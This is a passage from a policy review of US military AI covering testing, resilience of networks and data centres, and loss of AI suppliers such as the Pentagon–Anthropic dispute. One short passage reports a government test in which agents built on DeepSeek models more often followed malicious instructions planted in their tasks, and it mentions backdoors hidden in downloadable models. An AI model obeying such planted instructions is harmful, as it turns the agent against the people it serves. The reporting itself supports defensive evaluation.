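The review's argument rests on published procedures, not on experiments with military agents. Its interviewees came from the team's personal contacts, and classified programmes may already fill some of the gaps. But the Pentagon's office for developmental testing (DTE&A), which examines systems while engineers are still building them, agrees with part of the review's argument. Its *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* calls comprehensive testing unrealistic for such systems. Engineers can test an aircraft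 wing at a few speeds and estimate how it will behave at others, because they have a theory of airflow. Machine learning has no comparable theory, and a small change in the input can produce a very different output. The office wants testing to continue after fielding, but its undated web page offers only a guidebook and emerging guidance, because the office has no formally approved policy yet.

### One scenario, from claim to expiry

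In one of the review's five scenarios, an agent maintains the shared map for a group of warships. It combines radar, aircraft reports, submarine sonar and allied data, decides which source to query next, and keeps its memory when the watch changes.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. the agent infers from a vessel's slow speed that it is a fishing boat, and stores that label. The officer who takes over at 4 a.m. sees "fishing boat" on the map, with no sign that it is an inference. The agent now has less reason to query the vessel again, because its map no longer shows a gap there. By the third watch, everyone treats the label as fact. The agent's memory has changed since it was tested, but its software version hasn't, so the rules don't require a retest.

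A narrow claim about this agent might be that, over three watches in ordinary sea traffic, it marks every inference as an inference and rechecks each one within two hours. Testers could replay a day of recorded sensor data 30 times from the same starting memory to measure normal variation. They could then plant a false label and time how long it persists. A recording contains results only for the queries made that day, but this agent chooses its own queries, so some trials would need a simulator or real ships.

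To decide when the evidence expires, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent and running it on a sample of the live data. If the working agent drifts too far from the copy, the staff should retest it, even if the expiry date is months away. Nobody has yet established how much drift is too much, so the task group's commander could set a provisional limit and take responsibility for the remaining doubt, provided the commander also has the authority to switch the agent off.

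### The 30-day rule and the June memorandum

The Pentagon's January strategy sets a 30-day deadline for new models, which leaves little time for wartime testing, and its Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements that aren't in statute. When the board waives a test, it should record who accepts the remaining uncertainty about whether the model will hold up in wartime.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, reinforced the 30-day deadline and called for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also made assurance one of its four pillars, defining it as ensuring that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that it follows the law. Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum named no office to do this and directed no money to it. It is therefore unclear who at the national level is responsible for resolving the remaining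 doubt about whether the models will hold up in wartime.

Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many barriers long overdue and don't want the old rules back, but they criticize the Pentagon for not expanding its capacity to evaluate models accordingly. On 1 May, it increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff and facilities.

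### A smaller test office and less public reporting

The Pentagon's capacity for independent testing has shrunk. Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after weapons such as the M16 rifle had reached troops without adequate testing and failed in combat. According to the watchdog group POGO, the office lost more than half of its staff in 2025 and then cut the number of programmes it oversees from 251 to 152. DOT&E plans to study the effects of recent staff reductions across the Pentagon's testing workforce. It says testers need more expertise in software integration and data analytics to measure the performance and risk of AI systems.

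On 30 July 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this would strengthen operational security. POGO says the removal appears to be illegal because the law requires an unclassified annual report to be published online. In mid-August, the documents were still on the site for anyone who knew their addresses, and POGO has since posted links to them. Outside analysts have therefore lost little so far, but the loss would be serious if the office stopped publishing new reports.

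DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) makes the official case for faster testing. It says contractors, developers and operational testers should share data and test together from the start, because faults are cheaper to fix early. Live tests of every combat situation aren't feasible, so the office wants to use more simulation, as long as testers keep checking the simulations against physical results. The office maintains that it has kept its independence. Joint testing could well save months, but a test office with half its former staff will find it harder to challenge a contractor's data.

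### Whether delay costs lives

Supporters of rapid fielding argue that people also die when testing delays the use of AI. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a US drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven was not involved in the strike. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that a member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance to the project, and wrote that the ten would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras without delay. Another team member said that an algorithm would never have taken a 2011 shot that killed friendly troops.

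A Google engineer who opposed the project replied that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this goes too far, because software can notice civilians whom people miss. Still, Kraus considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear. The Kabul argument also holds only if the models of the time would have detected the danger. That is doubtful, because the Air Force's experimental targeting model was right only a quarter of the time in the same year.

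Delay does lead to more deaths if the new model is better than what it would replace, and commanders need tests to find out whether it is. Kane and Chaudhry add that skipping tests can slow adoption, because operators stop trusting a model whose failures nobody has identified, and bypass it. Something like this happened to Project Maven in 2017, when special operators in Somalia found its first algorithms useless and disconnected them.

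Thirty days is enough to run 300 computer trials at ten a day, or even 3,000 at 100 a day, if the scenarios already exist. It isn't enough to film launchers in every season or to learn how an agent behaves after three months of accumulated memory. A headquarters could meet the deadline by fielding the new model only for the tasks that the computer trials cover, and keeping the old model for the rest until field trials support using the new one more widely.

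## Keep networks and data centres working under attack

Even a model that has passed every test is useless to a unit that can't reach it. The largest models run in data centres that may be thousands of kilometres from the fighting. The equipment in between can break down on its own, and an enemy can jam, hack or bomb it.

### From the command post to the model and back

Suppose an officer at a forward command post asks a remote model which nearby bridges can carry a 40-tonne truck. The officer's tablet sends the question by radio or satellite to a ground station, which forwards it over fibre cable to a data centre. A login service there checks the officer's identity. The servers then run the model, look up the bridges in a database and send the answer back by the same route. The servers need electricity and cooling throughout.

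| Part that fails | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Radio or satellite link | The question won't send, or the answer stops halfway. The map stays on screen but no longer updates |
| Fibre cable beyond the ground station | The same, although the satellite terminal shows a good signal |
| Login service | People already logged in may carry on until their session expires. Everyone else gets an error, as if they had mistyped their password |
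| Data centre | Every function that runs there stops at once |
| Power | Nothing at first, because batteries and generators take over. If they fail too, the whole data centre goes down |
| Cooling | Answers slow down as the servers protect themselves from overheating, and then stop |

Staff at a command post may be unable to tell whether they have lost a service because their antenna is jammed or because the data centre is on fire. Two quick tests can help. If a service in a different data centre works over the same link, the link is fine, and if the original service works over a second link, the data centre is fine. Staff in the rear should also tell units which part has failed, because otherwise a crew may leave cover to move an antenna that was working.

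Power and cooling equipment is often the easiest part of a data centre to hit. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines are exposed, so an attacker can shut down a site without hitting the server halls.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, "objects" hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the United Arab Emirates at about 4:30 p.m. local time and started a fire. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents computers and storage to companies and governments. In an update quoted by 404 Media, it said firefighters had shut off both the site's power and its backup generators during the fire.

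A second site in the Emirates went offline the same day, and a drone exploded close to a third, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* dates all three strikes to 1 March, while The Stack reports that the Bahrain site went offline on the 2nd. The explosions damaged buildings and power supplies, and water used to fight the fires did further damage. Several large Emirati banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing app Careem reported disruptions. According to Fortune (2026), AWS confirmed the drone strikes late on 2 March, nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, so a customer who waited to learn the cause before switching to a backup would have lost that time.

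Amazon did not say whether the strikes affected military work. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that when asked whether the three sites held US government or military workloads, an Amazon spokesperson only pointed to the public status page. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosts US military workloads there. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government operations in the United States, but that contractors' data and non-operational data may have been in the damaged buildings. The US military also ran Anthropic's Claude on AWS for some intelligence work, as Kahn notes, but it isn't known whether the strikes interrupted this use.

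Iran hit the sites several more times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. On 30 April, AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). On 15 September, AWS told customers that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had restarted elsewhere by then, using backups or data they could still copy (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

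### Why three zones were not enough

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are physically separate data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. If one zone burns down, the others should keep the region running. The region in the Emirates has three zones, and the strikes knocked out two.

The design works well against separate accidents. If a fire or flood has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying any given zone in a year, the chance of losing at least two of the three that year is about 3 in a million. But an attacker can target all three at once. If each attack has a 50% chance of success, the chance of losing at least two zones is also 50%. In the common-cause formula, one enemy decision is a shared cause for every zone within range. Zones in one region must be fairly close together to copy data to each other almost instantly, so they are also within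 reach of the same drones.

The damage in Bahrain spread across several zones and, according to AWS, exceeded what even its multi-zone services were designed to withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). These services automatically keep copies in more than one zone, so a customer could have followed the usual advice on redundancy and still lost everything stored in Bahrain.

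Buying more capacity in the same region is an expensive way to prepare for an attack. If three zones must carry the full load after losing one, each needs enough capacity for half the load, and the customer pays for 1.5 times the capacity it uses. To survive the loss of two, each zone needs enough capacity for the full load, and the customer pays for three times what it uses. Two complete copies in regions far apart would cost about twice as much as one, and a local attack could destroy only one of them.

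### When the satellite link fails

Forward units without a cable connection often reach the data centre by satellite. Ukraine's forces depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and on its military-grade version, Starshield. On 24 July 2025, a failure in SpaceX's own software took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that the service was down along the whole front and that crews had flown combat missions without a video feed.

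The next month, another global Starlink outage left two dozen unmanned US Navy boats drifting off California for almost an hour during a test, according to Jeans's *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. In earlier tests, in April 2025, the Navy had struggled to control several boats and flying drones at once over Starlink. A Navy safety report described by Marine Link attributed this to the amount of data they used. Radios from Silvus and a network from Viasat also had problems in those tests, so a backup link needs testing under full load too. Nobody was attacking the network in any of these tests, and jamming would probably have made the results worse.

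On 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began to lose their connection when they moved faster than 160 km/h. Ukraine had no warning, and units cancelled missions. One army corps reported dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds at only 110–120 km/h (The Straits Times, *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military*, 2026). At that speed, a drone flies about 300 to 670 metres before its pilot regains control. The next day the limit fell to 60–80 km/h, which a truck can exceed, and a day later it rose again (Meduza, *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink*, 2026). By 24 October, Ukraine's defence minister was reporting stable connections above 400 km/h (Blann and Morton, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*, 2026).

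That first cap lasted ten days, but the cap was back by 12 November (Zoria's *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (2026)). President Volodymyr Zelensky said it covered the entire front line and the occupied territories, and that interceptor drones had become too slow to catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones, some of which had hit their targets (Meduza's *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front* (2026)). The cap was still in force on 27 November. Two Ukrainian military sources told Myronyshena that it was causing heavy drone losses and cancelled missions (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (2026)). One of them said it applied only over occupied land, a smaller area than Zelensky had described.

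The cap halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). A drone that normally flies at 320 km/h would need 75 minutes instead of 38 to reach a target 200 km away, giving air defences twice as long to shoot it down.

SpaceX told Ukraine there was no restriction, only a technical issue, while Musk has said that the use of Starshield is up to the US government. Whoever ordered the cap, a test at a command post would have missed it, because a stationary terminal would have worked normally. Units should test a link at the speed and in the place where they will use it.

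### Pentagon networks and the NSA outage

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who is responsible for securing and defending the Pentagon's networks, told a conference in September 2026 that the military had put off maintaining them for three decades, "to our potential peril", and could no longer delay patches (software updates that fix security flaws). According to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026), he said that AI lets attackers chain together flaws that look insignificant by themselves, and that zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws attackers can use before a fix exists) had increased tenfold. His criticism carries some weight because he is responsible for these networks himself. But he gave no count of overdue updates, so his speech is better evidence that the problem is growing than of how large it is.

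Tests in which the Pentagon's own teams played the attacker support his concern. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office reviewed such tests of weapon systems from 2012 to 2017. Two testers got into one system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team imitated an attack by rebooting a system, and the operators didn't suspect anything because unexplained crashes were normal for it. These results are old and concern weapons, not the networks that carry AI. But a unit whose connection often drops could similarly mistake an attack for a routine fault.

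In November 2026, software patching caused an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government systems. Its classified internal network, NSANet, began to fail intermittently on 17 November. The agency closed its headquarters to most employees by that evening and was mostly back to normal on the 20th. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said some systems had not come back up after patches to PHP, a common programming language. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* also attributes the outage to patching PHP vulnerabilities.

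The NSA called the work "scheduled routine maintenance", so it is unclear how urgent the patches were. It also said its mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational, and a source quoted in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) agreed that classified work had continued. The source said logging in strained the network more than anything else, so managers staggered employees' arrivals even after the network was working again. A headquarters that lets everyone log in at once after restoring its systems could bring them down again.

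### Whether to patch at once or test first

Stanton wants patches installed without delay, but he also won't accept a change he doesn't understand if it could cut off soldiers in combat. A simple calculation shows when each concern should win. Suppose, for illustration, that an untested patch has a 5 per cent chance of causing a three-day outage, and that a week of testing on a copy of the network cuts this to 1 per cent. Until the patch is in, there is some chance each day that an attacker uses the flaw and causes a 30-day outage. The expected loss is:

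hours lost = 24 × (chance of a bad patch × 3 + days of waiting × daily chance of attack × 30)

The staff could also patch a tenth of the machines, wait a day and then patch the rest. Suppose this catches four out of five bad patches. The result for this option includes the small loss on the first tenth.

| Option | Hours lost if the daily chance of attack is 0.1% | Hours lost if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
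| Patch everything at once | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Test for a week, then patch | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Patch a tenth, wait a day, patch the rest | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Of the first two options, patching at once is better when the daily chance of attack is above about 0.06 per cent. If AI makes attacks more likely, as Stanton says, this will be true of more patches. Patching in stages is better than either option in both columns, but only if the first tenth is typical of the rest. The calculation also leaves out the extra days without protection while a bad patch is being fixed.

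An average doesn't show when outages happen, and timing matters more in war than in an office. Losing a network for three days is a nuisance in a quiet month but could be a disaster on the first day of a campaign. Commanders can ask for a short freeze on changes to circuits that troops in combat are using, and accept the risk of attack during those hours. Stanton suggests using a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, to forecast the effects of a change. Staff should never patch a system and its backup on the same day.

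### What the remedies cost and what they leave exposed

A copy in a distant region is the best protection against the loss of a building, and it saved most AWS customers. It needs a second set of computers and regular copying. If the copying runs hourly, an attack can destroy up to an hour of new records. Some governments forbid certain data to leave the country, so the affected customers had to wait for local repairs (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Using a different cloud company for the distant copy also protects against one company's faults, but staff must then maintain two versions of the software.

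Light in a fibre cable travels about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip to a data centre 5,000 km away takes at least a twentieth of a second. That delay hardly matters for a written answer, but it could matter for steering an interceptor. The cables are a bigger weakness. Gorman points out that data-centre capacity has grown quickly while the variety of international fibre routes has not. Spare computers may also be hard to find, because everyone in a damaged region looks for them at the same time.

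Small models on local hardware keep working when both the link and the data centre are gone. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At four bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. One with 70 billion takes up 35 gigabytes and needs a powerful workstation. If that workstation draws one kilowatt around the clock, a small generator powering it burns roughly 8 litres of diesel a day. The small model will usually give worse answers than the large one and has to be tested separately, but it suits narrow jobs such as translation, searching manuals or marking vehicles in images. An enemy who captures the computer also gets the model and any data stored on it.

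A second kind of link, such as long-range radio, can keep a unit connected when satellites fail. The unit has to buy the equipment, carry it and practise using it, and most backup links are much slower. At 9,600 bits a second, a page of text takes about 2.5 seconds to send, but a two-megabyte photograph takes 28 minutes and live video is impossible, so the unit should decide in advance which messages go first. The two links can also depend on the same ground station or cable, so both belong on the dependency map.

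Storing data forward means keeping copies of maps, stock figures and orders on the unit's own computers. The storage costs little, but the copies stop updating when the link drops, so the screen should show the time of the last update. Two people in different places may change the same record while the link is down, and someone has to decide which version is right when it returns.

People can't use local copies if they can't log in. With offline login, the tablet checks a signed credential on the user's card without contacting a central server. But a captured card will keep working until the tablet reconnects and headquarters can cancel it, or until the credential expires. A credential valid for 24 hours limits that danger, but it would lock users out partway through an outage as long as the NSA's. One valid for a week would outlast such an outage, but a captured card could be used for up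 to seven days. Units close to the enemy probably need the shorter period, with an officer on site who can renew credentials.

The table compares how far each remedy helps with three kinds of loss.

| Remedy | Link to the unit lost | Data centre destroyed | Login service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant region | No help | Full service after the switch | Helps if the region has its own login service |
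| Local model | Basic answers | Basic answers | Helps only with offline login |
| Second kind of link | Slower service | No help | No help |
| Data stored forward | Last copy stays readable | Last copy stays readable | Helps only with offline login |
| Offline login | Opens local tools | Opens local tools | Opens local tools |
| Rehearsed restoration | No help | Shorter outage | Shorter outage |

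For a forward unit, stored data and offline login are the sensible first purchases because they are cheap and together help in all three cases. A large headquarters would be harmed more by losing its data centre, so it should pay for the distant region first. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official quoted by Kahn, suggests that data centres in the Middle East may also need missile defence. Those interceptors would not be available for air bases or cities, so this makes sense only for sites that cannot be replaced with a copy elsewhere.

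Staff need to practise restoring from backups because an untested backup may be incomplete and moving the data takes time. Restoring 100 terabytes takes about 22 hours over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days over one of 1 gigabit a second. A drill takes staff time and spare computers, but the commander learns from it which of those two times to plan for. Staff should restore the login service first, then the data, then the models, and let users return in groups.

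## Prepare to lose an AI supplier

A headquarters can lose an AI model even when the model and its computers work properly, because the supplier stops providing it or a government bans it. A second data centre doesn't help, because a ban covers every copy. In 2026 the Pentagon had to give up Claude, Anthropic's language model, after building it into Maven and other classified systems.

Most losses are less dramatic, such as a supplier retiring an old version of a model. Suppliers do this regularly, usually with some months' notice, and prompts written for one version may work differently on the next. A military can also lose a supplier within days if the two sides fail to agree on contract terms, a court orders the company to stop selling a product, or the supplier goes bankrupt. Sanctions can also make it illegal to serve a particular customer. After the United States sanctioned the chief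 prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself.

### The dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it was the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on the government's classified networks. The most detailed public history is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance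 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally used against foreign adversaries. Hegseth also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

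Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, on the eve of the Iran war, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

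The Pentagon holds that the military must be able to use technology for all lawful purposes. In a statement quoted by O'Brien and Toropin (2026) in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, it said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude mid-operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Media reports linked the questioning to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president.

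Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said its two limits applied to broad areas of use, not individual operations. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance when they wrote existing law. He told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation Michael cited, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

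### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under a broader procurement law from 2018. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block uses the Pentagon considers necessary (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to a blog's account of the opinion, it didn't matter whether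 Anthropic's motives were good (Bot Mutiny (2026), in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers sabotage and deception, not limits that a contractor states openly.

That designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Vincent reports that 17 former national security officials supported the request a week later. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

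The rulings also address how much power a supplier has over a model it has already delivered. The California court found, on evidence the government didn't rebut, that a deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself and that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down. The D.C. Circuit replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. If both courts are right, a supplier in Anthropic's position has much more control over later versions than over the installed copy, which it can do little to affect, so a customer in a dispute should have time to switch. In this case, the Pentagon had to remove working copies because its own leaders ordered it to.

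### What removal required

Removing one model and installing another is simple, according to a source close to Palantir cited in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* But engineers must then disconnect and rebuild each link between the model and other software, and the new model needs security approval for classified systems. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on those systems takes months.

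Experienced users also lose some of what they have learned. After months with Claude, they knew which prompts worked badly and which answers to check. Kahn worries that people will keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

Pentagon users estimated that replacing Claude could take up to 18 months, three times the phase-out period, according to the trade publication Capacity. Most of that time would go on adapting tools, rebuilding connections and revalidating systems. The estimate may be high, because many users didn't want to switch. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that some were delaying and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. But before the ban, one official had also conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because its rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses (Axios, *Pentagon threatens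 to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

Some agencies began looking for their dependencies only after the ban. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which is what a dependency map is for. Trade associations told the California court that contractors had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. Lockheed Martin, by contrast, expected minimal effects because no part of its work depended on a single language-model vendor. This was only a forecast, made in the first week, but it is plausible for a firm that already used several models.

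### Whether the replacement succeeded

OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. By 20 March the Marine Corps had decided not to use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). TechNews (2026), a Taiwanese site, reported from an internal memo that the Air Force Research Laboratory had told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September.

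On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved, Maven had moved "months ago", and the rest would follow by the end of the month. That was 195 days after the ban, so the switch took longer than the six months allowed but apparently much less than 18 months. He also told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and found Grok much faster than both.

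Michael had led the dispute and had an interest in reporting success. He didn't say whether the 90 per cent referred to users, systems or requests, or how many uses of Claude the Pentagon had dropped instead of moving to another model. There seems to be no public confirmation that the remaining 10 per cent has moved, or published comparison of the old and new models' errors on military tasks. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But the news reports of continuing trouble that they link to date from March, so those reports don't contradict Michael's later account. The Pentagon has probably replaced Claude in Maven, but outsiders can't tell whether the new models do the work as well.

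Another official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of connections between GenAI.mil and other software, such as email. This suggests that users could lose much of their speed if a replacement lacks the old connections, even if its model is just as good. The official's comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

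### Why eight cleared vendors may not be eight replacements

The Pentagon's main remedy was to expand from one cleared vendor to eight in May, which Kane and Chaudhry say outpaced its capacity to evaluate. Michael says relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors. His argument is sound, and having several vendors also strengthens the Pentagon's bargaining position.

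But clearance only means that a vendor's product may run on the network. It doesn't show that the product can do what Claude did in a particular Maven workflow, or that the vendor has enough computers to take over when demand is high. Adding model vendors also doesn't reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir, which owns the platform the models plug into.

The same dispute could also arise with several vendors at once, because the Pentagon wants the "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. OpenAI had already amended its agreement after the first announcement to add protections against surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted. Different companies' models can also share errors, so having eight of them is weak protection against a wrong answer.

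Each vendor adds accounts, connections and stored data that an enemy can attack, as *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) stresses. For a function essential to a mission, one tested alternative is therefore better than seven untested ones.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In the Israeli case, the supplier withdrew some services. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, began a review. On 25 September it said it had disabled some cloud-storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

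The Guardian reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data centre within days of the August article, and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli security official said the cut-off did not damage the military's operational capabilities. Outsiders can't verify this, but the unit would have had much less to lose if it had already moved its data.

A customer without fast connections could not have left so quickly. Moving 8,000 terabytes at 10 gigabits a second takes about 74 days, and moving it in a week requires more than 100 gigabits a second. The unit also had several weeks' warning from the press, which another customer might not get. A headquarters that keeps its own current copy of the data doesn't depend on a fast connection or advance warning.

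### What makes a switch quick

The time to change models depends mostly on work that staff can do before a dispute starts. As a rough estimate, if each step follows the last:

days to switch = approval + (workflows × days per workflow) / teams + retraining

Suppose, for illustration, that a headquarters has 40 workflows that use a language model. Each of four teams needs ten days to rebuild and retest one workflow, security approval takes 60 days, and users need 20 days to learn the new model.

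| Preparation | Days to switch |
|---|---|
| None | 180 |
| Twice as many teams | 130 |
| Standard interface, which cuts the work to four days per workflow | 120 |
| Second model already approved | 120 |
| Standard interface and second model already approved | 60 |
| The same, with the ten most important workflows already running on the second model | Same day for those ten, 50 for the rest |

With a standard interface, every tool sends its requests in one format through the same software. To switch models, engineers change that software instead of all 40 tools. They still have to retest the workflows, because a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another. The software is also a new shared point of failure, so it belongs on the dependency map.

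The headquarters should own copies of everything it has added to the model, including documents, prompts, settings and test questions with known answers. It should store them in common file formats outside the supplier's account. The test questions let staff compare a new model with the old one on their own tasks within days.

Keeping a second supplier's model in live use gives the best protection but costs the most. If that model handles a tenth of the daily requests, its approval stays current and some staff already know what mistakes it tends to make. The second supplier also needs spare capacity. If it can only double its share at short notice, four out of five requests will have to wait, so the commander should decide in advance which ones go first. The headquarters can test these arrangements by running on the second model alone for a day each quarter.

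Finally, the contract can include a right to keep running the installed version after the contract ends for, say, the 18 months that Pentagon users thought they needed. The military must also hold the model's files on computers it controls, or the right will be of little use if the supplier goes bankrupt. The right wouldn't help against a ban by the military's own government, and an old model gradually falls behind and gets no fixes for newly discovered weaknesses.

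### Models with downloadable weights

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. A supplier can't take back a downloaded copy. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. A military that respects licences should still have its lawyers read the terms before relying on such a model.

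| | Closed model from a supplier | Model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| If the supplier withdraws | Service ends, unless the customer has the files and the right to run them | Existing copies keep working |
| If the customer's government bans it | Customer must remove it | Customer must remove it |
| Quality | Usually better | Usually somewhat behind |
| Hosting, security and retesting | Shared with the supplier | Mostly the customer's job |
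| Where an enemy can study it | Harder to obtain | Anyone can download it and practise attacks |

Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. They do not send data to China when their weights run on an isolated military computer; that common objection applies to apps hosted by the Chinese companies. Hidden behaviour is a more serious worry, because ordinary tests can miss a backdoor.

There is also evidence that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were poorly protected against attack, though this is not evidence of sabotage. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek models and found that agents running on the most secure one were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their task. The centre has a mandate to support American AI, and the models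 it tested are now old.

American and allied forces have little reason to risk using a Chinese model for command or targeting, since OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral also publish model weights. Even if a Chinese model were safe, it would be a poor fallback because a government could ban it at short notice. For summaries, translation and document search, a somewhat weaker model that a headquarters has tested on its own tasks is a reasonable fallback.

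### Allies on American platforms

An ally that uses an American platform can lose access through a decision in Washington that it has no say in. In March 2025, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images on a US government service for several days, although the images and software still worked. The satellite company Maxar confirmed the suspension. NATO and Poland, which have bought Maven, have to consider that they could lose access in the same way. A smaller risk is that if Washington bans a model, Palantir may have to replace it in allied versions too, and allies would then have to retest their workflows on a schedule they don't control.

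Hosting the platform at home protects against some of this. An American order could still stop updates, support or new models, but a local installation might keep running for months if the licence allows it and the software can start without contacting the supplier.

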